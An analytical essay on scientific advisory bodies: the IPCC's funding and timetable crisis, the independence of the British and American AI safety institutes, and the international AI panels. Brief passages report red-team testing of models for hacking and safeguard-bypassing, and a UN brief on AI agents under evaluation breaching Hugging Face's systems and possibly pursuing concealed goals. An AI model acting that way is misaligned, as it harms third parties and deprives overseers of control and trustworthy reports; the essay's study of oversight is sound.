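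American scientists have mostly stayed involved in the IPCC. The US government nominated nobody for the seventh assessment, but universities and other bodies did, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions across the three main reports. Several charities and a new alliance of American universities have helped with the travel costs that the government used to pay. The government no longer has a say in the wording of the summaries. That may speed up some approvals, but a future administration could point out that the US never approved the summaries.

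Money was a more immediate worry. The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct donor, the EU. According to the Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia Pacific*, it gave an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden, and more than 80% of member governments have never given anything. The IPCC's budget is only about $9 million a year because its authors are unpaid. When Trump cut the American contribution in 2017, other countries made up for it, and the United States later resumed paying. This time they have been slower. By the climate talks in Bonn in June 2026, the IPCC had received 19% of its approved budget for the year, an IPCC official told delegates in a speech reported by the Pacific news service PINA.

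In April 2026 Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said that the existing money should last until the cycle ended in 2029, except in the worst cases. "I don't have existential angst about it at the moment," he told Inside Climate News. By December he was calling the situation existential, mainly because of a quarrel among the countries that had stayed.

### The quarrel over the timetable

Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the next one ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three main reports of the seventh assessment in time for it. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted (Basu 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, the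 panel failed for the sixth session in a row to agree on a timetable. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan 2026) lists the four options delegates had reached.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
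| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical part of the stocktake finishes in June 2028, and even the fastest of these options would deliver only the physical science by then. The countries are really arguing about what information politicians will have at the summit.

The countries that want more time say that a compressed schedule would shut out scientists and officials from poorer countries. India told the meeting that its concern was their "meaningful participation". Claudia Hitaj, who represents Luxembourg on the IPCC, called this a pretext in woxx's *COP-Gespräche 2/3* (2026), though she accepts that the shortage of capacity is real. She thinks some countries want to keep the newest findings out of the stocktake, especially those on cutting emissions. When the panel resumed its talks online in December, more than 30 African countries had warned of unreliable electricity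 and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part. Both explanations can be true, since some countries may lack capacity while others simply want delay. But Saudi Arabia's preferred dates would put two of the three reports after the summit, which suits its interests as an oil exporter.

The disagreement spread to the budget because some countries rejected spending plans that seemed to assume the faster timetable. Without an approved budget, the IPCC's staff are not allowed to spend even the money they have, as Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks. On 4 December, less than a month before 2027 began, countries agreed on a partial budget for that year, which Skea called a "severe compromise". They postponed the decision on the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore. Robert Vautard,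 who helps lead the physical science group, found the IPCC's announcement too optimistic and said that the work could go on only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

More than 115 authors, including some from China and India, had signed an open letter pledging to keep working without a budget or a timetable. Expert review of the first physical science draft had already run from August to October as planned. Scientists could probably finish the chapters on their own, but the report would then lack the government approval that sets the IPCC apart from other large groups of scientists.

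The IPCC has survived the exit of its largest donor, at least for now, and lost money and administrative support more than expertise. It is more vulnerable to governments that remain, because it decides by consensus. A hostile majority cannot close the IPCC, as one closed the Office of Technology Assessment, but a majority also cannot overrule a few countries that refuse to agree. Requiring every government's consent gave the summaries their authority in 1995, and in 2026 the same requirement nearly stopped the staff from doing their work. The panel had foreseen part of the problem and in 2017 considered how to fit its cycles to the five-yearly stocktakes, but the task group it set up also ended in deadlock.

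### Influence on the debate and on emissions

The IPCC has largely set the terms in which governments discuss climate change. They negotiate in degrees of warming and tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the IPCC's fifth assessment (2013–14) helped inform the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. Even so, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. They might have been higher still without the IPCC, but nobody can measure by how much, because cheap solar panels, the price of gas and the growth of China's economy have also had large effects.

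Some laws can be traced to an IPCC report. In 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested in Paris. It found that holding warming to that level would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. That October the British government asked its Climate Change Committee whether to tighten the national target. The committee recommended net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and Parliament made this law in June 2019. The report led to the law through a committee that had a legal duty to advise and a government that had already decided to ask for its advice. Most countries have no equivalent committee, and the IPCC requires its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", so it cannot tell them what to do. In October 2026 a UN report concluded that limiting warming to 1.5°C was no longer feasible.

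## Have government AI safety institutes been independent and lasting?

The IPCC reviews published research. That would not help a government find out whether a new AI model can break into a hospital's computers, because the model may be only weeks old and its developer holds most of the evidence. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, calls these institutes a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy, which is close to Guston's idea of a boundary organization.

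### Testing, methods and advice

Most of the British institute's best-known work is testing. A company gives the staff access to a model, often before release, and the staff try to make it do harmful things, such as exploiting a software flaw or bypassing its own safeguards. They report what they find so the company can fix the problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want the institute to take on more work, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

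Testing many models in the same way also reveals trends. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, models that can manage a one-hour task today would be followed by models that can manage a four-hour task in ten months. Narayan, the AI minister, cited the finding to Parliament that September in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026).

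The institute's staff also build tools and publish research. Anyone can use their testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes do, including the American one. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, has published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. It has also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

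The staff's advice to ministers is mostly private. But on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish the briefing it had just given him, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The briefing was a letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, titled *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

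### Who the institutes answer to

The British institute easily meets the first of Guston's three criteria, because its published test results are boundary objects. It largely meets the second, because it employs researchers from universities and AI companies alongside civil servants, and some of its leaders are familiar with both research and government. De Zoete, for instance, was Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI.

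It does not meet the third, which requires separate lines of accountability to scientists and politicians. The institute is a directorate of a ministry. Ministers set its budget and remit, and no scientific body appoints its directors or has to approve its findings. When a committee of MPs took evidence on AI safety in October 2026, the institute appeared on a panel with senior government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of AI companies and the companies' representatives had separate panels.

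Scientists have some informal power over the institute. They can criticize its published methods, refuse to work with it, or leave for an AI company that pays more. A government that ordered the staff to distort their results would probably lose many of them. But that would punish the government only after the damage was done, and only if someone outside found out.

AI companies have more direct power, because the institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the company provides it. The institute depends on ministers for money and on companies for its most valuable material, and neither represents the scientific community. Staff who want access to future models have a reason to soften their criticism of current ones. No public evidence shows that they have done this, though outsiders would struggle to detect it when only the company and the institute have seen the full results.

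### Britain: a new name and a narrower remit

The UK institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, whose specialists were its first staff. It survived when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, whereas the US Office of Technology Assessment closed within a year of the Republicans' 1994 victory. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law that would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. Two years later Parliament had not passed such a law.

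In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and other crimes, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. According to Rachovitsa, a specialist in human rights law, the institute's public documents also replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes and public accountability.

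Rachovitsa concludes that the institute now works only on security, meaning threats from malicious people, and has given up the wider study of harm. That seems too strong, because research on how chatbots persuade people is not about hackers or weapons, and the directors' letter to Burnham was about methods for keeping AI systems safe as they grow more powerful. But the loss of work on bias and discrimination matters for independence, because ministers could exclude those harms without the consent of a board or scientific council.

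The British institute's funding has grown since it was renamed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American body's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists a further £120 million for the institute, announced in October 2026, among several security measures. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, and it has kept recruiting specialists even though companies pay better.

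The ministry above it has also changed. The institute's website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but responsibility for science has moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In October the institute, the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre issued a joint announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Without a statute, the institute's place in government can change with each reorganization.

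For now the institute is close to the centre of power. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and has asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He was free to publish the directors' warning because it supported the policy he was announcing that day. A warning that contradicted the prime minister would better test the institute's independence, but there is no guarantee that the public would see it.

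### The United States: three names in three years

The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month.

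That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to Rachovitsa, NIST had told scientists who worked with the center to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The center also did not take part in the second and third rounds of joint testing by the international network of safety institutes.

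The center still tested models and published some of the results. In September 2025, for example, it reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were less capable and easier to misuse than American ones. The administration wanted American companies to win, so it welcomed this finding, which therefore does not show that the center could publish unwelcome ones.

The center lost two directors between April and July 2026. The Associated Press reported that the government hired one in April and fired him within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall left while Washington was rethinking how it oversees the most advanced models.

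The Commerce Department played down Fall's departure. An official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one. Officials expected to name somebody within weeks, but more than three months later they had not.

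By October the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a senior Commerce official who said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would mean the White House did not simply take it over.

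The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why the center's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, said the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center but said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned a report on risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a descendant of the committee that Nixon abolished.

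Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, as the history of Eisenhower's science committee suggests. The Commerce Department was never a strong barrier to political interference, since the commerce secretary also serves the president. The center's silence is more worrying than its move, because Congress, scientists and the public can no longer check its work.

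OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company that expects government testing may well prefer one competent national tester to many state rules. Industry support is therefore weak evidence that the center is independent, even if the request is sincere.

### Access by agreement

Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. This weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute's access thus depended on a foreign government over which it had no influence. It regained access after 17 days, which is long enough for a company to finish testing a model and release it.

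A parliamentary inquiry reached a similar conclusion in November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British AI safety law.

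The government has started to seek such powers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to be followed by secondary legislation and consultation with industry. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as far broader, allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Burnham said the government would pass it.

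Smith objects that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs quick access to American and Chinese models. If the rules are too demanding, companies may release their models in Britain later or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The British delays came before the new clause, so it cannot have caused them. But they show that companies are willing to keep a model out of Britain, which limits what any British law could achieve.

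| Place | What the law requires of AI companies by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No duty to give the institute access to models; a bill with new powers is before Parliament |
| United States (federal) | No duty to submit models; an executive order asks for voluntary review |
| California | Published safety plans and incident reports, but no duty to let the government test a model |
| European Union | Access for evaluation if the European Commission demands it, with fines for refusal |

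The voluntary American system began under President Biden, and Trump has kept it. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor them. In the EU, the AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission could start enforcing those powers in August 2026. The Commission's AI Office is a regulator as well as a source of expertise, so companies give it access because the law requires it. This legal access does not protect the office's staff from politicians, because they work for the Commission.

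The British staff could test the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without asking the developers, because the models are open-weight and anyone can download them. They can also test closed models after release, as any customer can. But they need permission to access a closed model before release, when a warning would be most useful.

### What survived each change

The two institutes began in the same month with similar names and jobs. Three years later, both are legally weak, but they differ in almost every other way.

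| Feature | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed once, in 2025 | Changed in 2025 and again in 2026 |
| Remit | Testing for dangerous abilities kept; bias and free speech dropped | Testing kept; emphasis moved towards standards and innovation |
| Leadership | Two directors in post | No permanent director since July 2026 |
| Staff | Growing | Departures, and three senior officials due to move to the White House |
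| Testing agreements | Still voluntary, with a 17-day interruption | Still voluntary |
| Publications | Continuing | Stopped by August 2026 |

The institutes' name changes have mattered least. Britain's institute kept testing after it became the AI Security Institute, and the American center kept publishing after its first renaming. The most damaging losses in the United States came later. The government replaced one director within days and left the post without a permanent holder after the next one resigned, and the reports stopped. The center is still open, but outsiders now learn less from it than they did in 2025.

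In 2025, members of the international network of institutes rejected a British and American proposal to rename it, Rachovitsa reports, but by the end of the year the network had adopted a name without the word "safety". The head of South Korea's institute objected to the new American and British priorities, saying "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear". A network gives a national institute's staff shared methods and colleagues abroad, but this one could not make the American center join its tests.

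Inspect may be the most durable thing either institute has produced. Its code is public and other institutes and independent evaluators use it, so their testing could continue even if ministers closed the British institute. Somebody would still have to update the code as models change, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think making Inspect an industry standard would need sustained government support.

### A model from car exhausts

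The Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and carmakers funded equally, has some protections that the AI institutes lack. These sponsors approve appointments to its board, but the board runs the institute without them. The board appoints two separate committees. The research committee asks the sponsors what they need to know, chooses the studies and oversees the researchers. The review committee, which takes no part in that work, examines the finished study, commissions outside reviews and writes a critique, which the institute publishes in the same volume as the researchers' report. Readers can therefore see what independent experts thought of a study, including one that a sponsor dislikes.

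The institute has also checked studies that it did not fund. In 1993 and 1995, two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, and the EPA relied on them when it set new limits in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers could not publish it because they had promised to keep participants' medical details confidential. Harvard University and the American Cancer Society, which held the data, asked the Health Effects Institute for an independent reanalysis. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa got access to the records and reported in 2000 that it had reproduced the original results, which largely held up under other statistical methods.

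AI has a close equivalent to that dispute. A company may say its tests show a model to be safe, but refuse to publish the details because they would reveal trade secrets or help criminals. An institute that both sides trusted could examine the confidential results, repeat the most important tests and publish a verdict without revealing the secrets. The British institute already sees some confidential material, but it has no duty to publish a judgment on a company's safety claims. The MPs listed the lack of independent verification among their ten gaps.

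A separate review committee would also suit AI testing. Experts who had not run the tests could examine the methods and publish a critique along with the results, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This would give scientists a formal role they lack in both the British and American institutes. If the committee had the right to publish, a minister could not secretly suppress a finding.

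Equal funding from government and industry would be harder to copy. A new British laboratory for AI and biological threats will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for use of their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and the laboratory can spend them only on the products of the company that gave them. The carmakers gave cash, and never more than the EPA did. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but if the government paid for testing in the same way, the companies would contribute more than the government to the testing of their own products.

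Balanced funding had a drawback even for the Health Effects Institute. Guston and colleagues report that its budget stayed at about $6 million a year for two decades because the original agreement had no provision for raising it. Prices roughly doubled in that time. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute in 1993 and found that its research was good but lacked relevance and timeliness. It recommended relaxing the funding rule, finding sponsors outside the car industry, adopting a strategic plan and improving relations with existing sponsors. The institute responded by widening its board, sponsorship and subjects, and by adding reanalyses to its work.

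The carmakers also had a reason to pay that AI companies lack. In 1977 Congress required them to show that their products did not endanger public health, so they needed research that the EPA would believe. No British or American federal law puts a similar burden on AI developers. Until one does, a company can leave a joint institute when the findings become inconvenient, and even a well-designed board could not stop it.

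The poor timeliness that the Academy found would be a bigger problem in AI. The Health Effects Institute could spend years on a study because the chemistry of exhaust fumes changes slowly, but staff testing an unreleased model may have only days or weeks before the company launches it. A review committee could not finish its critique in that time. The staff would have to give their advice first and have reviewers check their methods afterwards, so that they could at least correct any mistakes before testing the next model.

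## Can the international AI panels outlast their leading scientists?

Only about a dozen governments have an AI safety institute. The rest have to rely on what those institutes, AI companies and well-known scientists choose to publish. Since 2018, politicians, scientists and technology executives have proposed an international panel, usually modeled on the IPCC, to review the evidence for everyone.

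Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research that governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. He also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body that began work in 2026. Both therefore rely on one scientist's reputation more than the IPCC has relied on any of its chairs.

### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

France and Canada announced a plan for an international panel in December 2018. The French government's discussion draft, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, gave states, industry, scientists and civil society seats on a steering committee and had participating countries commit to considering the panel's conclusions. The plan turned into the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 28 countries and the EU that did research but never became a common reference for negotiators. In October 2023 Eric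 Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned Bengio's report a few weeks later.

The UN took up the idea in September 2024, when its expert advisers called for a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024) and member states agreed to create one. The comparison was routine by the time the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The AFP story in SpaceDaily, *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), described a body that aimed to be to AI what the IPCC is to climate.

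### Reasons not to copy the IPCC

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop of AI and international relations specialists and doubted that any single institution could do all the assessment work. An assessment should be quick, rigorous, open to every country and politically acceptable, but these aims conflict. Countries that worry more about missing out on AI may ignore an assessment that covers only the most advanced models, while covering everything slows the writers and gives governments more to argue about.

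The most obvious difficulty is speed, since the IPCC takes years to complete each cycle. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second International AI Safety Report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In July, the UN panel said the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If that rate applied to programming, the half hour would have become an hour between June and September.

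Companies also hold much of the evidence on AI, whereas climate researchers work largely with data from public weather stations and satellites. Even published AI research often appears before peer review. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the safety report's writers therefore accept some sources that haven't been peer reviewed, judging them on originality, impact and transparency. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel takes many of its figures on capabilities from developers, even though it criticizes them for assessing their own safety.

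Experts also disagree more about the gravest risks of AI than climate scientists do about warming. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail and estimate how likely each one is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) found no agreed way to do this for AI. Most work on catastrophic risk is qualitative, and researchers dispute both the scenarios and the numbers to put into them. Climate modellers could debate the range of a single quantity, climate sensitivity, but AI researchers have no equivalent.

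Bommasani, the first-named author of California's report on AI policy, thinks disagreement is a reason to organize the search for consensus. The IPCC uses fixed terms for degrees of likelihood and can describe rival interpretations side by side. Bommasani distinguishes reviewing evidence, which the safety report does well, from getting a scientific community to agree on what it implies. Writing before the UN panel existed, Bommasani thought nobody was doing the second job and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, take it on, while conceding that the conference depends heavily on industry money.

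Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate assessments. The UN would run a slow, broad one with governments taking part, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a fast annual one on advanced AI, based at a permanent institution outside the UN. They warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the treatment of risk without gaining the legitimacy that governments bring. The UN then set up a panel of scientists whose reports do not need government approval.

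### How the two bodies work

The UN panel's rules come from a four-page resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The safety report has no founding treaty or resolution. Its authority comes from the Bletchley summit, and the British government and the chair set its procedures.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
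|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Authors | A chair and about 30 writers, with over 100 experts contributing | 40 members, whom the secretary-general recommends and the General Assembly appoints for three years |
| Role of governments | Over 30 countries and international organizations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The Assembly hears updates and can end the mandate, but does not approve reports |
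| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio founded | The UN's digital office, with staff from two other UN agencies |
| Money | Britain commissioned the series and employs part of the secretariat | Existing UN budgets and voluntary donations |
| Pace | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates between them | Preliminary report in July 2026, first brief in September, annual report due for May 2027 |

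Bengio and the other writers had full discretion over the 2026 safety report, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it. Governments' nominees can object to the report but cannot block it. Ireland's nominee objected in 2024, recording a brief dissent that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". China, India and Saudi Arabia all nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The United States is not among the countries listed as nominating one, although OpenAI, Anthropic and many American academics reviewed drafts. The 2026 edition also covers less than its predecessor. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

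More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Inquirer reported that an American diplomat complained of a "nontransparent" selection and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." In the IPCC, a government that hostile could have spent days disputing the wording of a summary, an opportunity it did not have here.

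No panel member has a veto, but any of them could have declined to sign the July report, which would then have recorded the disagreement. Bengio told the General Assembly that nobody declined, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel, told delegates that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, and that they should read the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Critics have said much the same of the IPCC's reports, but those take years to write. Ressa said at the launch that members wrote the July report in about a month and a half, using figures that ran only to May, according to UN Transcripts.

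### A brief within months

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The resolution lets the panel write such briefs whenever it sees a need. By comparison, the IPCC took almost three years to deliver its special report on 1.5°C of warming.

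The panel was fast partly because it skipped steps. It released an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, and its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), describes no outside review. No UN body had to approve the findings. An error like the IPCC's glacier date would have had fewer chances of being caught, and the founding resolution has no procedure for correcting errors.

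Judging by the announcement, the panel worded its main claims carefully. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Its default explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it also raised the more serious possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

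But the announcement also includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with the wider research that the panel cites. Journalists and ministers' aides are more likely to repeat that line than the definitions. IPCC authors have to defend such sentences before government delegates, who sometimes weaken them, with or without good reason.

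In June, Ressa had listed the briefs that members were discussing, including ones on the environment, child safety and governance, but not loss of control. The panel may have chosen this subject in response to events, as the EU had asked how members would keep up between annual reports. Or it may have started with the subject that most concerns its best-known member.

The brief's effect is hard to isolate because it came out 13 days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when Congress and the press were already discussing loss of control. A politician who raised the subject that week could have heard about it from many other sources.

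### Criticisms of the UN panel and the replies

Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries while the UN was designing its AI panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution to settle the matter. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides how authors report, handle conflicts of interest and approve texts. The UN panel's members had to work out most of this themselves, with a report due in five months.

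Tucker and colleagues accept that this is not evidence of capture, but they object that outsiders cannot check. The July report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. It also says that no member endorses every point but doesn't show where members differed, even though the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from opposition to the panel itself.

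Ressa answered in June that members continuously disclose conflicts of interest and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. These rules may well work, but delegates have to take her word for it. The panel would lose little by publishing its method and areas of disagreement.

The same goes for members who work for technology firms. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. They know things about current models that professors do not, and each serves in a personal capacity. But most of these large firms either compete with OpenAI or have invested in it or its rivals, which matters when the panel is judging an OpenAI failure. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential too, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish the declarations and to have such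 a committee, with rules on when members must step aside.

Critics also fault the panel for its weak ties to governments. Developing countries wanted a formal way for states to guide the panel, but richer countries opposed it. Pouget argues in *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* that on global issues scientific independence is often "a recipe for political irrelevance". Bengio replies that a panel that made recommendations would quickly become politicized, and that choosing policies is the job of the Global Dialogue, the annual UN meeting to which the panel reports.

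Governments disagree about whether the panel should make recommendations. At the June briefing, China hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations, and Kenya and the Philippines also looked forward to some, while India and Switzerland warned the panel not to make any. Bengio's position is safer for now, but his argument covers only recommendations. Governments could approve a summary of the panel's findings, as they do in the IPCC, without the panel giving them any advice. Approval would make the findings hard for governments to disown, which is the IPCC's main advantage, but it would also bring the IPCC's delays.

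Oweke describes UN agencies as competing for mandates and shrinking donations, and says governments did not want to entrust the panel to the UN's digital office alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). On the day the panel launched its report, the ITU helped announce a different AI commission, co-chaired by the chief executive of Salesforce.

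Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to how the panel defines AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped the phrase in 2023. The panel's definition describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor people. Salvaggio fears that lawmakers will copy it and lose sight of the companies that design these machines. He traces the wording partly to Bengio's interest in AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect.

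The panel did consider designers. Salvaggio quotes its finding that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, and Bengio told reporters at the launch that AI "is not some God-given thing" but something people develop under rules they can change. There is also a reason to leave out "human-defined objectives", because a definition with that phrase would exclude agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, which are the subject of the September brief. Still, the panel could revise the definition in its 2027 report to mention developers without claiming that they choose every goal.

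### Who uses the reports

The safety report has had more time to reach readers. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, then director of Britain's AI Security Institute, discussed it in a public session at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to it. The nominated advisers are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the British government's list of members for the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN secretary-general's science advisers recommend it as further reading in a brief on deceptive AI on the United Nations University site.

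The UN panel also uses the safety report. When Britain asked how the two would avoid duplication, Ressa replied that the report had been an important source and that the panel had relied on its synthesis. This is sensible for 40 people with six weeks to write. But a diplomat who finds the same warning in both documents should not count it as two independent confirmations, because the documents share a chair and some of their evidence. Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist on the panel, was also a senior adviser to the safety report.

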